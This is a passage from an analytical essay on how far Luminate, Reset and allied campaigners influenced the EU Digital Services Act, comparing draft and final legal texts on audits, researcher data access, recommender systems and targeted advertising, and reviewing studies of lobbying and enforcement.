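Critics objected that a billionaire with a political agenda was managing a supposedly independent witness. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, Greenwald described a "sprawling P.R. and legal network" behind Haugen and saw the campaign as a threat to free speech online. Daniel Castro of ITIF, a think tank partly funded by large technology companies, called her an effective activist but not a real whistleblower in *Frances Haugen or How to Make a Career as a Whistleblower* (2021). The objection has some force, because Reset had a detailed legislative programme before it met Haugen, and people who choose a witness's audiences can affect a debate without changing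 her testimony.

In a reply that Evans quotes from Politico, Scott said that Haugen wanted Europe's politicians to hear her account and that "we know who she should talk to". He thereby conceded the critics' point that Reset helped her gain access to politicians, but not their suspicion that it shaped her message. Luminate was also open about its interest, promising to "directly support" efforts to open a broad public debate about her disclosures.

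Haugen also had some independence. *Facebook whistleblower sits atop publicity juggernaut* (Melvin and Lee, 2021) credited her success partly to powerful backers and professional publicity, but also to a lucky investment in cryptocurrency. According to a New York Times report quoted by Greenwald, she accepted help from Omidyar-backed groups only for travel and similar expenses. She had taken the documents to the press before Scott began working with her, and their content was not affected by who later booked her meetings. Politico's story appeared 19 days before the Brussels hearing, so members of the Parliament could take her backers into account.

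European activists disliked parts of her testimony, which is the best evidence that neither Reset nor the campaign scripted it. EDRi's *Platform Regulation* (2021) welcomed her warning that deleting content faster would not solve the problem, but criticised her for dismissing mandatory interoperability, which would let people communicate across different social networks. She also saw little benefit in letting users replace a platform's recommender system with one from another company. EDRi thought both measures would help create the "human-scale" social media she said she wanted.

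EDRi's complaint about advertising is the most telling. Haugen had argued in London and Brussels that collecting personal data led to the spread of hate speech, but her remedies relied on transparency and went little further than the existing draft. EDRi wanted to phase out advertising based on personal data. The People's Declaration called for an end to surveillance advertising, and Reset considered limits on data collection the most important policy. If her backers had been deciding what she said, they would probably have had her take a stronger position on advertising.

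The tour did not bring every European campaigner into contact with Haugen. In December, a month after the hearing, Article 19's *Letter to Francis Haugen* (2021) asked her for a first conversation and for access to the Facebook documents, which the campaigners wanted to use in their lobbying and lawsuits.

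## What the legal texts and outside observers say about influence

Reset could have influenced the DSA before December 2020, while the Commission was drafting it, and afterwards, while the Parliament and the national governments were amending it. Drafts are public only for the second stage. The European Parliament printed its January 2022 amendments beside the Commission's wording, and the final text, published by the Council of the EU (2022), shows what remained after the trilogue.

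### Three versions of the law

The European Commission's proposal, *Single Market For Digital Services (Digital Services Act)* (2020), already contained audits and researcher data access, the two things Reset had asked for that year. It also contained risk assessments and a recommender option without profiling. Parliament strengthened all of these and added a partial ban on targeted advertising. Negotiators then removed some of Parliament's additions.

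| Subject | In the proposal from the start | Added by Parliament, January 2022 | Removed or narrowed in trilogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yearly assessment of illegal content, harm to certain fundamental rights and deliberate manipulation of the service | Risks from the platform's own design and business model; differences between countries and languages; consultation of civil society | Consultation moved to a recital; no explicit mention of business models |
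| Independent audit | Yearly audit by an independent organisation at the platform's expense | Auditors' access to data; 12-month limits on other work for the platform; Commission vetting of auditors; a "seal of excellence" | Vetting and seal removed; limits cover only services related to the audited matters |
| Researcher data access | Access for vetted academics | Access for vetted non-profits; no explicit mention of trade secrets; one-year deadline for detailed rules | Trade secrets restored; non-profits must count as research organisations to get non-public data; deadline removed |
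| Recommender systems | Very large platforms explain the main parameters and offer an option without profiling | Explanations from other online platforms too; disclosure of what the system is optimised for | Disclosure of optimisation goals removed |
| Targeted advertising | Labels on advertisements; public archive on very large platforms | Ban on targeting with minors' or sensitive data; refusing consent as easy as giving it | Consent rule removed; ban limited to profiling and, for minors, to cases where the platform is reasonably certain of their age |

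The change to risk assessment matters most for Reset's aims. The Commission's draft counted harm to elections as a risk only if it resulted from "intentional manipulation" of the service, for instance by fake accounts. If a recommender system promoted false election videos because people kept watching them, the company could have argued that the draft didn't cover this. Parliament added risks "inherent to the intended operation of the service", including amplification. The final law treats harm to elections as a risk whatever its cause, and requires companies to examine their recommender systems. This is close to Reset's idea of controlling artificial amplification, though nothing in the drafts connects the change to Reset.

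A match with Parliament's wording also does not prove that Parliament was responsible for it. The governments had their own version, in which the Council of the EU (2021) marked changes to the Commission's text. Some safeguards in the final law, such as the ten-year limit on using the same auditor and the separate route to public data, appear in neither the Commission's draft nor Parliament's amendments, so they must have come from the governments' version or from the trilogue.

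The Commission had proposed labels and an archive for advertising, but no ban. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU lawmakers reach agreement on Digital Services Act following last-minute legislative amendments* (2022) reproduces a news report that the full Parliament made important changes to the committee's text, which fits SumOfUs's claim of "late-stage" victories. The final text kept the ban on using sensitive data in a binding article, although campaigners had complained in March that France was moving it to a recital. Parliament had also wanted people who refused tracking to have "other fair and reasonable options" for using a platform, a provision very close to the People's Declaration's second demand, but the final text left it out.

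### Did campaigners defeat a trade secrets exemption?

After the January vote, SumOfUs told its members that they had defeated a "trade secrets" exemption, which it called a loophole that would have shielded platforms from accountability. It said this win had widened access to platform data for outside researchers, including civil society.

Under the Commission's draft, a platform could ask the regulator to change a request for data if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or "confidential information, in particular trade secrets". Parliament deleted "in particular trade secrets", both there and in the paragraph on the detailed rules that the Commission would write later, but kept "confidential information". The deletion would have helped researchers argue that lawmakers wanted a narrower exemption. But since a trade secret is by definition confidential, a company could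 still have used the clause to protect the workings of its recommender system.

Parliament even protected trade secrets elsewhere in the same text. Its new article on recommender systems required platforms to disclose what those systems were optimised for, but "without prejudice" to the rules on trade secrets.

The trilogue restored the deleted words. Article 40(5) of the final law again lets a platform cite "confidential information, in particular trade secrets" when it asks for a change, and the paragraph on detailed rules contains the phrase again. SumOfUs therefore won only a partial victory over the exemption in January, and the final law reversed it. The negotiators also dropped the trade secrets clause from the article on recommender systems, along with the disclosure it had qualified.

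The final law limits how far a company can take the argument. The regulator makes the final decision, and recital 97 states that commercial interests "should not lead to a refusal" of data necessary for the research. It suggests technical protections such as data vaults. Although the recital is not binding, a regulator could cite it against a company that called its whole recommender system a trade secret.

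The legal texts better support SumOfUs's claim about civil society. The Commission proposed access only for researchers affiliated with academic institutions, while Parliament opened it to "civil society organisations representing the public interest". The final law requires affiliation with a "research organisation", a term borrowed from EU copyright law. According to recital 97, this may include civil society organisations that conduct scientific research primarily to support their public interest mission.

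A non-profit institute that studies disinformation could therefore qualify for internal data on how often a recommender system showed the false election videos. A campaign group that occasionally commissions a study probably could not, and SumOfUs looks more like a campaign group. SumOfUs could still seek public data under Article 40(12) if it met the conditions. The final law gave civil society more access than the Commission had proposed but less than Parliament had voted for.

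### Praise from four lawmakers

SumOfUs also published thanks from four members of the Parliament. Karen Melchior, a Danish Social Liberal, wrote that the campaign's "united front paid off" in defeating the media exemption and winning a majority for protection against tracking advertisements. Alexandra Geese, a Green, thanked campaigners for helping to expose the industry's interests and bringing the debate "back to the facts". Paul Tang, a Social Democrat, said that civil society had won. Kim van Sparrentak, another Green, credited the movement with making sure people's voices were heard against the lobbyists.

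All four favoured stricter rules, and three of them had posed with the People's Declaration in November. SumOfUs also chose which messages to publish. A statement from a member who had planned to vote the other way would be much stronger evidence. Melchior's message is the most useful because she names particular votes and says she thought the campaign had helped by uniting civil society and taking the debate into the mainstream. None of the four messages mentions Luminate or Reset.

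Geese's political group, the Greens/EFA, also claimed some of the credit. In December 2021, it published a list of provisions that it had "successfully pushed through" in committee with its amendments. Both accounts could be true, since campaigners often supply arguments for amendments that politicians were already inclined to propose.

SumOfUs made its victory look more impressive by writing that the industry had spent €97 million to fight the bill. The number appears to come from a 2021 report in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the whole digital industry spent at least that much a year lobbying the EU. It therefore includes spending on other laws and by hundreds of companies, some of which did not oppose the DSA.

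It probably also leaves out newspaper advertising. According to *Platform lobbying*, Facebook ran almost €7 million worth of advertisements about the DSA and its sister law in German newspapers in the first nine months of 2021. Its parent company, Meta, committed €8 million to EU lobbying in 2022, not far below Reset's maximum budget for all its work worldwide. The campaigners' opponents were certainly richer, but nobody knows how much they spent against this bill.

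### What researchers have found

*Platform lobbying*, by Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, draws on the EU's lobbying register, reports by watchdogs and news outlets, and documents released under freedom of information laws to study the companies' methods. It found mostly traditional lobbying, in which companies met senior officials and funded groups that claimed to speak for start-ups and small businesses. Google disclosed 33 meetings with the Commission in 2020. As far as the researchers could tell, the platforms did not use their apps to rally European users against the law.

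Gorwa and his colleagues did not try to measure whether the lobbying worked, and thought such research might prove impossible. The Commission's 2020 consultation drew responses from 2,863 stakeholders, and many of them would have changed their positions during the negotiations. Even if researchers knew everyone's preferences throughout, they would struggle to connect a change to a particular meeting, especially one behind closed doors. This also applies to AWO's meetings on behalf of Reset. Gorwa and his colleagues also warn that watchdogs tend to write about cases in which corporate lobbying seems to have succeeded. The same is true of campaigners and their funders.

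Their review of earlier research gives a reason to think the public campaign could have had an effect. Companies find it easier to shape technical rules when few people are paying attention. Once a subject becomes prominent, an industry's involvement can discredit a proposal. People vs Big Tech and Haugen's hearing drew attention to the DSA, which may have made it harder for wavering members to side with the platforms. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it changed a vote.

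Falkner's *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?* (2026) examined the result instead of the lobbying. She collected 664 policy claims from 280 articles in two specialist news outlets and compared the options under discussion with those the EU adopted. The four most contentious subjects were the tracking and profiling of users, platforms' exemption from publishers' liability, their obligations on illegal content, and their obligations on harmful content. She found that the law consistently favoured the platforms' preferences over options that would have done more for citizens' rights. The Commission's draft had already ruled out some of the stronger options.

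This fits Reset's record well. Its most ambitious demands were for strict limits on data collection and for liability when platforms promote harmful content, and Falkner thinks the platforms did best on these subjects. Reset got much more of what it wanted on audits and data access, which the Commission had included in its proposal. Falkner still considers the DSA a leap in regulation. She judges it against the options under debate, so a law could go well beyond the old rules and still count as favouring platforms. She did not investigate why lawmakers made their choices, so her study cannot show whether Reset prevented a weaker law.

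No study appears to name Luminate or Reset and assess their influence on the DSA, but *European Council documents on the Digital Services Act*, published by Reset Tech, bears on the question. It is a collection of restricted working papers from the Council of the EU, dated February to October 2021, including France's questions about the Commission's proposal and Spain's written comments on a compromise text.

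If Reset had these papers during the negotiations, AWO could have seen which governments had doubts about which articles and adapted its arguments, a real advantage in a closed process. But the collection does not show how or when Reset obtained the papers, which may have been after the law passed. They are evidence that Reset had access to information at some point, but not that it influenced a government.

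### Other explanations

The simplest explanation for the overlap between Reset's demands and the law is that the Commission wanted many of the same things. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a new digital strategy in late 2019, before Reset's public launch. The European Parliament adopted its own recommendations for a Digital Services Act on 20 October 2020, eight weeks before the Commission published its proposal. Brookings' *Platform data access is a lynchpin of the EU’s Digital Services Act* singled out academics' right to data in the first draft as key to the law's success. People vs Big Tech did not yet exist when the Commission wrote that draft. Reset had answered the consultation, but so had thousands of others.

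Parliament's changes had other supporters. A week before the January vote, 65 investors who managed or advised on more than $8.7 trillion of assets called for internet rules that respected human rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Commission proposes new Digital Services Act to overhaul European internet regulations*. Rogal reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the amendments on research access. Some smaller technology companies and European publishers lobbied the Commission for stronger rules against their larger competitors. These groups had their own interests and resources, and politicians who distrusted campaigners might have listened to them.

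The Facebook leaks are harder to separate from Luminate's work. They began in September 2021, so they cannot explain why the Commission had proposed audits and data access nine months earlier, but they could help explain Parliament's tougher mood that winter. The newspaper stories would have reached Brussels without Luminate or Reset, but if Haugen's testimony there persuaded anyone, the two organisations deserve part of the credit.

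### The provisions in practice

The DSA's rules on vetted researchers became usable only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Parliament had wanted the Commission to adopt the detailed rules within a year of the law's entry into force, by November 2023. That deadline was dropped in the trilogue, which drew much less attention than the argument over trade secrets but may have harmed researchers more. The Commission again referred to the protection of trade secrets when it explained its rules.

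Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. This is simpler than applying through a regulator, but it lets the company decide first who may study it. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes platforms as increasingly restrictive with their data, partly because they do not want competing AI companies to train on it. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, in part for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Campaigners can use the provision on public data themselves, though it was not among Parliament's January amendments.

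Most very large platforms have hired one of the Big Four accounting firms to audit them, according to Correia de Carvalho and Griffin's *Who speaks and who is heard?* (February 2026). This makes the audits less like public inspections than Reset's comparison with banks and drug makers might suggest. Regulators have also begun to compare risks across companies. *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), from the Polish regulator UKE, describes an EU-wide report in November 2025 that covered illegal content, dangerous products and risks to minors.

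Correia de Carvalho and Griffin focused mainly on who gets to influence this work. They held a workshop with 14 people from civil society, including researchers, journalists, activists and a content moderators' union, and did 21 interviews. Some groups lacked the money to do research or travel to meetings. Others lacked contacts in Brussels, or raised subjects that did not match regulators' priorities. Participants considered lobbying the platforms the least useful strategy, while many had high hopes for lawsuits.

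The study covers how the law is applied, so it cannot show who influenced the drafting. But in 2021 Reset had the advantages the study identifies: money, a law firm in Brussels and contacts among senior officials. A funder that pays for these things can help neglected groups be heard, or give more influence to groups that share its priorities.

American money creates a difficulty for European campaigners because the US government's hostility to the DSA has given more political weight to objections like Greenwald's to Omidyar's support for Haugen. American companies also paid to influence the law. Before the Commission had published a draft, a Google-funded study predicted that the DSA could cost Europe about €85 billion in economic output.

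European funding would address the complaint about foreign influence, but if it came from the EU institutions, campaigners would depend on the bodies they were trying to hold to account. Private European foundations would avoid that problem, though they have their own priorities. For now, American money is hard to avoid even in research on the subject. Correia de Carvalho and Griffin received part of their funding through Project Liberty, which the American businessman Frank McCourt founded.
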